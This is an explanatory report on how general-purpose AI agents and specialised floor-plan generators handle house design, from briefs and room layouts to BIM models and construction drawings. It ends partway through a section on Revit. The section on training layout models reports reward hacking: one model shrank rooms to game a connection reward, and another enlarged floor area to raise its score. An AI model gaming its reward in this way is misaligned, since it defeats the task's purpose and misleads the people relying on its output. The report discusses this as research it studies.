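# General-purpose AI agents and architectural design: what they can do, and what to expect in the next few years

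## What a general-purpose agent is and what architectural plans contain

A general-purpose AI agent is a system that takes a goal in ordinary language and pursues it over many steps with software tools. It opens files, runs programs, reads the results and chooses its next action. Companies sell these agents for any work that people do at a computer, rather than building them for one trade. Architectural design is a demanding test for them because a house design ends in a set of scaled drawings that must agree with one another and that a contractor will build from.

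Agents of this kind, for years only a forecast, are ordinary commercial products as of December 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026. It gathers context across a user's apps and files, breaks a complex task into smaller steps and works on it for hours (McNeal, *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job*, 2026). It is a modified version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and comes with the $20-a-month subscription, according to a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting (Сизов, *OpenAI створює агентів штучного інтелекту вже для будь-чого*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots, an assistant that completes tasks on the user's own computer, to subscribers on a cheaper plan (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

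It is still unclear which jobs these agents finish. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects and counts how often the AI's result is at least as good as the paid professional's. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 41.3 per cent for that model, compared with 21.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best of the three therefore falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

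The test job throughout this report is a small house. It has one storey, 120 square metres (about 1,290 square feet) and eight rooms: a living room, a kitchen, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and a store. The kitchen opens to the garden. The client's description gives only these details.

### The agent loop and the harness

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software around the model that turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent does this, and the same loop would work for the house.

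The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions, a description of the tools that the model may use, and facts about the working environment, such as the current folder. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to run a script that draws the walls of the house into a file. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The result might be an error message or an image of the drawing. If the image shows a bathroom door that swings into the storeroom, the model can correct the script and request another run. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message.

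That message may be a question, such as which side of the house the garden is on. It may also be wrong, because the loop ends when the model writes it, whether or not the work is finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, therefore distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent can report a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If the agent is designing a house, the outcome is the drawings it produces.

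Reading each result matters because mistakes compound over a long run. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of an error. If the agent caught none of the errors, about 13 runs in 100 would finish without one. If it checked its results and caught and fixed nine errors in ten, about 82 would. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a model that can see its own drawing is much more useful than one that cannot.

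Memory is the other constraint. The prompt grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. On a long drawing job, the agent can lose an early decision, such as setting the kitchen floor 150 millimetres above the terrace, unless the shorter version includes it or the agent can reread it in a file.

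Engineers call the software around the model the harness, though definitions vary. Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. This report uses "harness" broadly, to mean everything that gives a model its tools, files, memory and loop. An agent is a model and a harness together, so its test score measures the two combined.

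How much the harness contributes depends on the task. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on real construction documents, first with the standard harness of a programming agent and then with extra tools that broke the drawings down into text, layout and cross-references. With the extra tools, scores rose by an average of 32.2 points on technical questions about a single detail but fell by 3.6 points on checking whether a note described the thing its arrow pointed at. The models date from before the summer of 2026, so the scores are out of date, but the uneven effect is a reason not to treat any one score as a measure of the AI's overall ability.

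An agent can write code or commands that produce a drawing file. It can also operate design software as a person does, by clicking and typing, using screenshots to see the screen. The second method gives it access to any program with a graphical interface.

### Task-specific systems, general-purpose agents and general intelligence

People use the phrase "AI that designs houses" to mean very different things. A task-specific system makes one kind of output. *Architecture in the age of AI* (Greaves, 2024) shows the work of a designer who used Corbu, an AI design program, to turn one sketch into five façades for Milan Cathedral, each in a slightly different style. That task didn't require the program to read planning rules or list the windows.

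A general-purpose agent can draw architectural plans as one of many kinds of work. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Gallagher (2026), who has a background as an architect, gave thirteen models sketches of a simple house and asked them to draw construction documents. The best at the time was Claude Opus 5.5, which its maker recommends for everyday coding and office work. With skilled guidance, it produced drawings that Gallagher rated good enough for a permit on a simple building. As late as the spring of 2026, the strongest models had produced only crude drawings. Gallagher alone judged the results and also guided the model, so the test does not show how well the agent would do for a client who cannot read a drawing.

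Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, including learning new work, though definitions differ. A hypothetical AGI could join an architect's practice as a graduate does, learn the firm's habits from colleagues, talk a client out of a bad idea, and retrain as a cost consultant the year after. Greaves describes the part of the job that is hardest to write down, which is intuition about imprecise trade-offs and the skill to defend a decision to the client who will pay for it and live with it. An agent could draw a sound permit set for the eight-room house without showing any of these abilities.

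A general-purpose agent can call a task-specific floor-plan generator as one of its tools, much as an architect uses a specialist program for daylight calculations.

### From brief to building

Architects divide their work into stages, most of which end with the client's approval. The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) sets out eight stages, numbered 0 to 7, in its Plan of Work 2020. *Defining the architect's basic services*, a guide from the American Institute of Architects (AIA), has five phases that cover much the same work under other names.

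Work starts with the brief, the client's statement of what the building must provide. At this stage, which RIBA does not count as design, the client's team also agrees the budget, gathers site surveys and checks that the required rooms can fit on the site.

In the next phase, concept design, the architect proposes an overall form, reviews it with the client and revises it, and the brief may change in response. The proposal includes the room layout, which has to show that each space has the area it needs and that the right rooms are next to each other. For the example house, that means a kitchen on the garden side and, most likely, bathrooms within a few steps of the bedrooms. American architects call this phase schematic design and also use it to look up the zoning rules.

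Then the architect and the engineers test whether the concept still works with structure, pipes, ducts and wiring added. Britain called this stage developed design until the 2020 plan renamed it spatial coordination, according to Designing Buildings' *RIBA Plan of Work 2020*. The new name describes the stage better, because the aim is to keep beams and ducts from occupying the same space. The American term is design development. By this stage the concept should stay largely the same, and any change to it goes through a formal procedure.

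The design team then produces the construction set, the full set of scaled drawings and notes a contractor needs to price and build the house. Permit applications overlap with this work. In Britain, the planning application, which covers whether the house may be built on the site, usually goes in at the end of spatial coordination. The building-regulations application, which covers structure and safety, follows during technical design. A Californian city may handle both through one permit application. According to City of Sonoma's *Building Permit Submittal Requirements* (2017), the city sends each application to its planning department, which checks zoning, and also sends those for new construction to the fire department.

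During construction the architect's design work shrinks to answering questions from the site, sometimes with an extra sketch.

The order exists partly to avoid waste. RIBA warns that detailed work on an uncertain concept may have to be thrown away. If an agent can redraw a whole set in hours, less time is lost when drawings are discarded, and clients might ask for finished drawings of three different houses before choosing. The approvals are harder to speed up, because an engineer cannot usefully size the beams for a layout that the client is still changing.

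### What the construction set contains

Many firms now model buildings in three dimensions, but they still coordinate most design and delivery through sets of flat drawings, according to Mankodiya and colleagues. Each kind of drawing contains different information. The example house in the table is a plain rectangle of 12 by 10 metres.

| Drawing | What it shows | In the example house | Who relies on it |
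|---|---|---|---|
| Site plan | The plot from above: boundaries, drainage, utilities, distances to other buildings | Where the rectangle sits and where the garden begins | Planning and fire reviewers, the crew that marks out the ground |
| Floor plan | One floor from above, with everything overhead removed: walls, doors, windows, fixtures, dimensions | All eight rooms and the garden door | The client and nearly every trade on site |
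| Elevation | One outside face, straight on: heights, ground levels, materials | Four drawings: north, south, east, west | The client, planning reviewers, cladding and window installers |
| Section | A vertical cut through the building: framing, insulation, ceiling heights, roof | A cut through the kitchen and the terrace, with any step between them | Engineers, carpenters, permit reviewers |
| Detail | One junction at large scale | The sill of the garden door, where rain could get in | The people who build that junction |
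| Schedule | A table of repeated parts with size, type, fire rating and thermal values | One row for each door and window | Suppliers, cost estimators, energy reviewers |
| Structural plans | Foundations, beams, joists and bracing walls, with sizes and spacing | What carries the roof over the garden door | Engineers, foundation and framing crews, inspectors |

A drawing's scale depends on its purpose. The City of Sonoma expects floor plans at a quarter of an inch to the foot, or 1:48. At that scale, the example house measures 25 by 21 centimetres on paper. On a site plan at one inch to 20 feet, it measures 5 by 4 centimetres. A foundation detail can be drawn at up to a quarter of full size.

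The set is difficult to produce because its sheets depend on each other, so a convincing picture of a floor plan is only a small part of the job. A single bedroom window appears on the floor plan with a reference mark, on an elevation, perhaps in a section, as a row in the window schedule, and in a detail of its sill. If the client wants the window 200 millimetres wider, all of these have to change, and the beam above it and the energy calculation may have to change too. The sheets also refer to each other by number. A mark on one sends the builder to a detail drawing on another, and a wrong number sends the builder to the wrong drawing. Mankodiya and colleagues trace many delays before construction to inconsistencies like these, which arise as people write and revise the documents.

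Cities specify what they will accept. The City of Santa Clara's *Submittal Requirements for New Housing* (2026) runs to nine pages for a single dwelling, a duplex or an accessory unit. The floor plan must show the ceiling height of every room, the clearances around bathroom fixtures, the position of smoke alarms and the size of the attic hatch. The set also includes documents that are not drawings, such as energy forms, a soil report and, for many houses, structural calculations. If a required item is missing, the city may decline to start its review.

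### What a rough description leaves out

The client's description of the example house covers little of that list. Even its only number, 120 square metres, is ambiguous because it could include the outside walls. The City of Santa Clara counts them in the gross floor area. If the 120 square metres include walls 30 centimetres thick, the 12 by 10 metre rectangle has about 107 square metres inside, a difference the size of a bedroom.

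The description doesn't specify the site, its orientation or its ground levels. The architect needs the boundaries, the positions of the street and utilities, and any easement, which is a right that someone else holds over part of the land. Orientation affects the design of "a kitchen that opens to the garden" because low evening sun comes straight through the glass if the garden lies to the west, but not if it lies to the north, and the window schedule has to list how much solar heat each pane lets through. The garden door can open onto a terrace if the plot is flat, but on a slope it may need a flight of steps, with a handrail and a detail drawing.

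Cost rises with floor area, so RIBA has the client's team test the room list against the budget before design begins. A client who lists eight rooms without giving a budget may be asking for a house they cannot afford.

The structure is also unspecified, including whether the house is timber or masonry, which walls hold up the roof, and what kind of foundation it has. These choices depend partly on the soil. In Santa Clara, a new house needs a soil report specific to its site, and the report can be no more than two years old unless a recent update confirms it. If the soil is expansive, meaning it swells when wet, a licensed engineer must design the foundation.

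Local rules can prohibit a layout that meets every other requirement. These rules include setbacks (minimum distances between a building and the plot's boundaries), flood-zone requirements, and limits on the ratio of floor area to plot area. If the floor-area limit were 0.4, the example house would need a plot of at least 300 square metres.

An agent with web access can look up some of this, such as the zoning of an address, and it can ask the client about the budget. Somebody has to go to the plot with instruments to determine the soil conditions and exact boundaries. Until then, any drawing of the foundations is based on a guess.

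## Turning a rough description into a room layout

Every sheet in the construction set depends on a simpler drawing, the room layout, which fixes where each room goes, how large it is and which rooms share a door. To produce a layout from a few sentences, an agent has to extract the rooms, areas and connections, decide what the client left open, and place the rooms inside an outline. Programs for placing rooms have existed for years, and researchers have measured their performance closely, but most of them require someone to have done the first two steps already.

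### From the description to a bubble diagram

Architects sketch the connections between rooms as a bubble diagram, a graph with rooms as nodes and required connections as edges. Here, a connection is a door or an open passage. Eight rooms need at least seven connections for a person to be able to walk from any room to any other. The description of the example house lists the eight rooms and a door from the kitchen to the garden, but no connections between the rooms.

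The agent has to propose how the rooms connect. In a plausible first version, the living room connects to the kitchen, all three bedrooms and bathroom 1. Bathroom 2 opens off bedroom 1, and the store opens off the kitchen. The front door leads into the living room.

Some of these guesses matter more than others. The store could just as well open off the living room, and it would be easy to move. The client should decide whether bedroom 1 gets a private bathroom, because that leaves the rest of the household sharing one. The room list also has no hall, which the client may have intended or forgotten. Without a hall, everybody has to cross the living room to reach the bedrooms, but adding one would use some of the 120 square metres.

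It makes sense for the agent to ask when the answer would change how the household lives, and otherwise to list its assumptions for the client. Suppose it asks about the bathroom and the hall, and the client wants the private bathroom and no hall.

The room areas also have to be guessed. The 12 by 10 metre rectangle has 107 square metres inside its outer walls, and the inside walls take up about 3, which leaves 104 for the rooms. One way to divide that space is to copy the proportions of other homes. *HypergraphFormer* (Klimenko, Salehipour and colleagues, 2026) gives average shares for homes with three or more bedrooms in RPLAN, a collection of about 80,000 real floor plans from Asia. The living room takes up 40 per cent of the floor, each bedroom 14, the kitchen 7, each bathroom 5 and the storeroom 3.

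At those shares, the example house would have a kitchen of 7 square metres, barely big enough for a table. A client who mentions the kitchen and the garden together probably wants to eat in the kitchen, so the targets in the table below move 7 square metres to it from the living room.

### Scoring a faulty layout by hand

Suppose a program returns a layout with the areas in the third column. Its doors match the bubble diagram, except that bathroom 2 opens off the living room instead of bedroom 1 and the store has no door.

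| Room | Target (m²) | Faulty layout (m²) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 35 | 42 | 20% |
| Kitchen | 14 | 10.5 | 25% |
| Bedroom 1 | 15 | 15 | 0% |
| Bedroom 2 | 12 | 9 | 25% |
| Bedroom 3 | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Bathroom 1 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| Bathroom 2 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Store | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| All rooms | 104 | 103.5 | 0.5% |

The usual score for connections is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn the layout's graph into the one in the brief. Here the distance is 3: removing the door between the living room and bathroom 2, adding one between bedroom 1 and bathroom 2, and adding one between the kitchen and the store.

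The coordinates alone are enough to detect overlaps. Bedroom 3 runs from 0 to 4 metres along the south wall and is 3 metres deep. Bathroom 1 runs from 3.5 to 5.5 metres along the same wall and is also 3 metres deep. The two rooms overlap by 0.5 by 3 metres, or 1.5 square metres. That is only 1.4 per cent of the floor, but it makes the layout impossible to build, because the bathroom wall would stand inside the bedroom.

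The area error depends on whether it is measured room by room or on the total. The eight room errors average 90 / 8, or about 11 per cent. The error in the total area is only 0.5 per cent, because the oversized living room makes up for the small kitchen, bedroom and store. This layout would therefore get a nearly perfect score if the score were based on the total.

### How floor-plan generators learned to follow a brief

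Early neural-network generators, such as House-GAN in 2020, drew each room as a patch of pixels. HouseDiffusion, which Shabani, Hosseini and Furukawa published in 2023, instead represents each room in the bubble diagram by the corners of its outline. It first places the corners at random. A network trained on real plans then shifts them all a little towards a plausible layout, taking the required connections into account, and repeats this until they reach their final positions. The only input is the bubble diagram, so a client can't specify a kitchen of 14 square metres.

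In *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the plan as text. The request lists the rooms, their sizes, the connections between them and the total area in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The model answers in the same format, giving each room's corners in metres, so drawing software can use the plan directly.

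The researchers started from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages. In the first, they used requests paired with real RPLAN plans to train the model to predict each plan's text. After this stage, its layouts were plausible, but rooms still overlapped.

The second stage used verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can calculate from the output without asking a person. The model wrote four plans for each request, and a program gave each a reward R:

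R = 0 if the text is invalid or any rooms overlap

R = ½ × (connection score) + ½ × (area score) otherwise

The connection score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is an exact match with the bubble diagram. The area score is 1 minus the relative error in total area, with a minimum of 0. The faulty layout above would get an R of 0 because of its 1.5 square metres of overlap. Without the overlap but with the same areas, its area score would be 0.995, even though the kitchen is cramped.

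Training then compares the four plans. Suppose their rewards are 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.6, 0, 0.5 and 1.1. The training step makes the text of the last two plans more likely and that of the first less likely, while the second has no effect. This requires a program to score the plans, but nobody has to supply a correct plan. The stage took about two hours on 28 graphics processors.

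The choice of reward matters a great deal. In an early attempt, Lara and colleagues rewarded only connections, and the model learned to shrink the rooms until the connections came out right, regardless of the requested areas. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Adding the total area to the reward stopped it, but a model can still get full marks for total area with badly sized rooms. For plans with eight rooms, the average room-area error rose from 8 to 10 per cent in the second stage, while the share of plans with an overlap fell from 37 to 13 per cent.

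### What the 94 per cent improvement consists of

Lara and colleagues use an established measure called Compatibility, which is the graph edit distance used in the worked example. Lower is better, and the faulty layout would score 3. Another measure, misleadingly named Diversity, is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of pictures of generated plans with those of real ones. A lower FID means that the generated plans, as a group, look more like the real ones.

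The model trained only on homes with five, six and seven rooms, which makes the eight-room test harder. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Compatibility | Diversity (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| House-GAN (2020) | 5.3 | 66.4 |
| House-GAN++ (2021) | 3.9 | 32.9 |
| HouseDiffusion (2023) | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Lara and colleagues, best of 10 plans | 0.15 | 7.0 |

On average, the new method made about one connection mistake in every seven homes, compared with two or three per home for HouseDiffusion. This lowered the compatibility score, which measures such mistakes, by 94 per cent. FID, which measures how much the generated layouts as a group differ from real ones, was 26 per cent lower.

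Much of that gain comes from picking the best of several attempts. For each request, the program generated ten plans and kept the one with the least overlap, using Compatibility to break ties. Compatibility was 1.89 with one plan per request, about 24 per cent better than HouseDiffusion, and 0.02 with 100 plans. HouseDiffusion's 2.5 involves no such selection. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that system themselves for *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* and got an average of 2.54 over five repeats.

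Selecting the best of several plans is a good method in practice. The brief is known, so a program can count the mistakes in each plan and discard the bad ones. But selection would improve HouseDiffusion's results too, and the published comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the better model and how much from the extra attempts.

The FID result is weaker evidence. Klimenko and colleagues leave FID out of their own tests because the network it uses was trained on ordinary photographs. Plans can have overlapping rooms or the wrong doors and still resemble the real ones. In Lara and colleagues' results, the model had a slightly better FID before the second training stage, even though it made more mistakes then.

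Forty volunteers also compared generated plans with real ones and, on average, found the two equally realistic. None had experience of designing floor plans, so the result shows that the plans look normal to a lay person, but not that an architect would accept them.

The model also accepts requests in plain English, though connection mistakes rise from 0.15 to 0.37 per home. Those requests came from templates that listed every room size and connection. A real client's few sentences contain far less, so somebody still has to fill in the missing sizes and connections first.

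### Plans as tokens and as trees

The format a program uses to describe a floor plan affects which mistakes it can make and how easily someone can change the plan. Three other systems from 2026 also build on language models but use different formats.

*Tokenization Allows Multimodal Large Language Models to Understand, Generate and Edit Architectural Floor Plans* (Qin, Weber and Lu, 2026) describes HouseMind, which turns room shapes into tokens. A token is a unit that a language model reads and writes, usually a piece of a word. A separate network learns a fixed set of codes for outlines and room shapes, and the researchers add those codes to the model's vocabulary. The model then writes a bedroom as the label "bedroom" and a few shape codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into a picture of the room. Because each room has its own codes, the model can add or remove a room without changing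 most of the plan.

HypergraphFormer writes a plan as a series of cuts. In the example house, the first cut might separate the bedrooms from the living side, the next the kitchen from the living room, and so on until each piece is a room. The cuts form a tree, and the system stores the doors alongside it. Rooms made this way can't overlap or leave gaps. If the client wants a larger kitchen, the program enlarges it and shrinks the surrounding rooms, spreading the change evenly through the tree. The tree doesn't contain the outer walls, so the same cuts can divide a different outline.

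*HomeWorld* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2026) also uses a tree of cuts, but adds doors and windows and then furnishes the home in 3D. It is mainly meant for interior design and for simulating homes to train robots. The researchers trained the model on about 300,000 real plans. When they had it output room corners directly instead of cuts, 9.2 per cent of plans had overlapping rooms.

| System | Input | Output | What a user can change |
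|---|---|---|---|
| HouseMind | A text description and the building's outline | Labelled rooms, without doors or windows | Mainly adding and removing rooms |
| HypergraphFormer | A graph of rooms and doors; an outline to fill | A tree of cuts with door connections | Adding, removing, resizing and swapping rooms; turning the layout; redrawing the outline |
| HomeWorld | A text description with dimensions, rooms and positions | A plan with doors and windows, then a furnished 3D home | Furniture and objects |

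Of the three, HypergraphFormer produces the layouts that are easiest to revise, which matters because clients change their minds. Each edit is a short command, such as resizing a named room by a given factor, that a language model can issue as a tool call.

Even with a good format, many plans still have wrong connections. HypergraphFormer reproduced the requested graph exactly in 40.9 per cent of RPLAN tests, compared with 16.3 per cent for HouseDiffusion. In 12.3 per cent of HomeWorld's plans, some part of the home was cut off from the rest. Both HypergraphFormer and HomeWorld would benefit from a program that checks each plan and triggers a new attempt when it fails.

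### Layouts that score well and work badly

Even if a generator gave the example house all seven connections, no overlapping rooms and the right area for each room, five inside doors and the front door would open into the living room. They would take up wall space that the client needs for a sofa and shelves, and a guest on the sofa would look straight at the bathroom door.

An architect would probably suggest adding a hall, even though the brief has none. Scored against the original diagram, that improvement counts as ten mistakes because it adds one room, removes four doors and adds five others. The score measures agreement with the brief, even when the brief is flawed, as it is here. An agent that understands this would show the client the consequences of having no hall before it draws anything.

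#### Circulation

Architects can measure this kind of problem with space syntax, which studies how the arrangement of spaces affects their use. One basic method is to count the steps from one space to each of the others. In the example diagram, a person passes through an average of 1.3 doors to reach another room from the living room, and 2.7 from the private bathroom.

Suppose a layout puts bathroom 1 between the living room and the three bedrooms, so the family has to walk through it to go to bed. Every room is still reachable, so the plan would pass the connectivity test that Li and colleagues applied to HomeWorld. But the average distance is now 1.6 doors from that bathroom and 1.9 from the living room, which makes the bathroom the centre of the house.

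Jiang and colleagues compared the accessibility of rooms in real homes and generated plans. Their program divides each room into simple convex pieces, links the pieces through doors and calculates how accessible each one is. In four collections of real homes from 15 countries, shared spaces such as living rooms were the most accessible. This was usually true of plans generated by HouseDiffusion too, but the typical gap in accessibility between shared spaces and other rooms was 46.3 per cent smaller than in real homes.

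They then trained HouseDiffusion further, using the living room's lead as the reward. This again led to reward hacking. The model enlarged the floor area to raise its score, so the researchers had to add a penalty. With the penalty, the living room's median lead rose from 0.28 to 0.40 on their scale, compared with 0.62 for real homes.

A real-estate designer from outside the project compared 50 pairs of plans without knowing which plan came from the retrained model. The designer preferred the retrained model's plan in 34 of the 41 pairs where they had a clear preference, and an architecture student did so in 28 of 42. Compatibility hardly changed, from 2.54 to 2.57, and FID got worse. Two judges are very few, but their preferences suggest that the standard scores don't measure something that people notice in a plan.

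It isn't clear how far this criticism applies to newer generators. The eight systems that Jiang and colleagues compared did not include the language model that Lara and colleagues trained. A model that follows the bubble diagram more closely might also place the living room properly, if the diagram does.

*FloorPlan-LLaMa*, a 2025 paper, uses a different remedy. It trains a model to predict architects' preferences from their scores for how well plans function and flow, then uses those predictions as the reward for the generator. This can capture qualities that nobody has a formula for, but the generator also learns the taste of the architects who gave the scores.

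#### Daylight and orientation

The scores for connections, overlaps and areas don't depend on the site or the sun. Rotating the whole example layout by 180 degrees would leave all three unchanged, even though the kitchen would then face the street instead of the garden, or north instead of south. A bedroom with no outside wall would not lower them either.

HypergraphFormer's automatic correction step tries different rotations and mirror images, but it chooses the one that makes the rooms most nearly square. A separate command turns a chosen room towards a chosen side, which helps only if the user or the agent knows which side gets the light. Islam points out in *Graph-Based Autoregressive Machine Learning for High Performance Residential Layout Generation* that most machine-learning generators treat environmental performance as something to check afterwards, not as an input.

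Çelik (2025), an architect at Ostim Technical University in Ankara, tested the daylight in AI-generated homes for five climates, from tropical Jakarta to polar Tromsø. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and LookX, an image generator for architects, produced 31 plans as pictures. Only eight were usable, and Çelik redrew those by hand in drawing software and simulated the light inside.

Eight out of 31 may understate the share of usable plans, because Copilot made four pictures for each city and Çelik kept at most one. ChatGPT produced a usable plan for each of the five cities. LookX produced none, because its plans had no windows and were hard to read.

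The request for Winnipeg included south-facing windows to let in as much of the sun's heat as possible. ChatGPT's plan had large areas of glass on the south side, but in Çelik's simulations its kitchen got only 194 lux at noon in midwinter, well below the study's minimum of 500 for kitchens. In Jakarta, the living room in ChatGPT's plan got more than 900 lux at the equinoxes, well above the recommended 300 to 500. The tools were image generators from 2025 or earlier. They could draw features that matched the request, but they couldn't calculate the light. An agent of late 2026 can simulate daylight in its own layout and move the windows, although Çelik's study doesn't show how well that works.

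#### Homes from one region

A generator also learns the conventions of the homes in its training data. RPLAN contains single-floor homes from Asia, and the example house's 7-square-metre kitchen, which was based on RPLAN's averages, shows how local customs can enter a design without anybody choosing them. These homes differ from a detached house with a garden, and none of them has the staircase that a two-storey house would need.

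Klimenko and colleagues took models trained on RPLAN and tested them on 1,111 architect-designed homes with different sizes, bedroom counts and outlines. HouseDiffusion's share of exact matches fell from 16.3 to 2.6 per cent, but HypergraphFormer's rose from 40.9 to about 52 per cent. Training on one region therefore doesn't necessarily stop a generator from connecting rooms correctly elsewhere. However, counting correct doors doesn't show whether the room sizes and layout habits suit the new place.

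Lara and colleagues warn that good scores are not evidence that a plan meets building codes or is ready to build. Their rewards leave out daylight, escape routes, accessibility and structure.

### A specialised generator or a general-purpose agent

The strongest argument for a specialised generator is speed. HouseMind produces a layout in about two seconds on a single graphics card, so a firm can run it on its own computer and keep the client's details there. HypergraphFormer guarantees that rooms fit together without gaps or overlaps. Researchers have also tested these systems on thousands of plans, so a user has some idea of how often they fail. These are large advantages for a developer who wants to compare hundreds of apartment layouts.

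RPLAN's license terms allow only non-commercial research, and Lara and colleagues state that work derived from it must follow the same conditions. A practice that wants to use a layout generator for paid work may therefore need to train one on other plans.

A general-purpose agent can do what the generators leave out. It can read the client's description, notice that the list of rooms has no hall, ask about it, look up the plot and explain why it made the kitchen larger. It can also handle a request that no training set contains, such as a bedroom that has to fit a grandmother's loom.

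The main argument against agents used to be that they were bad at geometry. Lara and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, a few examples and asked for plans. The plans had missing rooms, outlines that did not close and areas that did not match the request, but the study used only prompting, so the models had no way to measure their plans and correct them. Qin and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drew generally reasonable layouts but missed specific requirements. All four models are now more than a year old.

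More recent evidence is encouraging but covers a slightly different task. The models in Gallagher's 2026 test drew construction documents from sketches in which a person had already arranged the rooms. None of the studies above tested a late-2026 agent on the eight-room benchmark, so such an agent's Compatibility score is unknown.

There is good reason to expect a low error rate. An agent can write a short program to run the three checks from the worked example. It can then draw a layout, count the mistakes, fix them and check again, which is a more flexible version of picking the best of ten. It could also use a generator to produce twenty quick layouts, discard the ones with errors and rotate the rest so that the kitchen faces the garden.

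For a single house, an agent is the better choice to lead the work, whether or not it uses a generator as a tool. Software can already catch most mistakes in how rooms are connected and sized. Mistakes in the brief are more serious. If the brief lists eight rooms and no hall, an agent can ask the client whether they really want no hall, while a generator follows the brief as given.

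## Turning a layout into a building model and construction drawings

A room layout is flat, and its walls are single lines. Before anyone can build the example house, someone has to decide each wall's thickness and height, how far above the floor the windows start, the slope of the roof and what supports it. Every sheet of the construction drawings must match those decisions.

Many firms record their designs in a building information model (BIM), a three-dimensional model whose parts carry data. A wall in a BIM is an object with a height, a material and a link to each door in it, and the software derives the plans, elevations and sections from the model. An ordinary drawing contains only lines. A builder reads two parallel lines 300 millimetres apart as a wall, but nothing in the file connects them.

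An agent can turn a layout into construction drawings in three ways. It can write code that controls design software, operate the software with a mouse and keyboard, or draw the sheets directly without design software. In the tests described below, only direct drawing produced a complete set of construction drawings.

### Writing code that calls design software

Large design programs have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other software can call. An agent could start the garden side of the example house like this, using invented but typical commands:

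```
wall = add_wall(start=(0, 10), end=(12, 10), thickness=0.3, height=2.7)
door = add_door(wall, distance_from_start=2.0, width=1.8)
```

The first line makes a wall 12 metres long. The second puts a door in that wall, so the software cuts the opening and moves the door with the wall. An architect can later select either object and change it by hand.

*Text2BIM* (Du, Esser and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind for Vectorworks, a BIM program. Several language-model agents turned the user's description into code, which produced a building model with walls, rooms, slabs, a roof, doors and windows. A separate program then checked the model against fixed rules, and the agents revised their code using its list of conflicts. The researchers used commands instead of a full description of the geometry because a typical BIM file is far too verbose for a language model to write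 well.

The system could model only what its commands covered. It couldn't make curved buildings or add the engineering detail of later design stages, and its checker tested the model for faults but not for breaches of the building code. Du and colleagues presented it as a feasibility study for early design, so an architect would still have had to produce nearly all of the construction drawings.

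#### Tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, is a standard for connecting AI agents to other programs, so developers don't need a custom connection for each agent and program. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) explains that a developer builds a tool once, and any agent that supports the protocol can call it. Cadalyst, a trade publication, reports that makers of building software are adopting MCP rapidly, and discusses integrations from Autodesk, Bentley Systems, Bluebeam and Trimble SketchUp.

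The connection between an agent and modelling software can be strict. *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling* (October 2026) describes an agent that builds structural models of tunnels in PLAXIS 3D, a program for analysing structures in the ground. The agent chooses an action, an MCP server translates it, and PLAXIS's scripting interface passes it to the PLAXIS engine, which carries it out.

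The server offers 19 tools, each with a fixed set of fields that the agent fills in instead of writing free code. If the agent makes up a field, the server rejects the call and returns an error that the agent can use to correct the call. This matters because language models can get the commands of specialised software wrong, as these commands rarely appear in their training data.

Other systems give the agent more freedom. In *Agent2BIM* (2026), the agent writes its own Python code for Blender, a 3D modelling program, to reconstruct existing buildings. It starts from an empty scene, builds the geometry, renders pictures of its model and reads the scene back to check it. It outputs the model file, the scripts, an inventory of parts and a list of open issues. A reviewer can use this list to start with the parts the agent flagged as uncertain.

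*From Point Clouds to Engineering Models* (2026) uses a similar arrangement with Rhino, another 3D modelling program. The agent writes a script that keeps the measured dimensions in one place and has one function to build the model and another to check it. Running the script again replaces all the objects from the previous run. If the example house were built this way, its ceiling height would appear once in the script, and changing it from 2.7 to 2.8 metres and rerunning the script would rebuild every wall.

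This method has two weaknesses. If an architect adjusts a wall by hand and the agent then reruns its script, the adjustment is lost unless someone has copied it into the script. The agent also decides what the checking function tests, so if it doesn't include a test for doors that open into each other, a model with that fault will pass.

#### Results in an architect's software

In *Giving AI actual write access in Revit*, Peng, an architectural designer at an American firm, tested how much of this works in Revit, Autodesk's BIM program. Peng began with Autodesk's own AI tools. The assistant built into Revit 2027 could create schedules and tag rooms, but it couldn't change anything already in the model, including the name of a schedule it had just made. Autodesk's MCP extension could only read the model.

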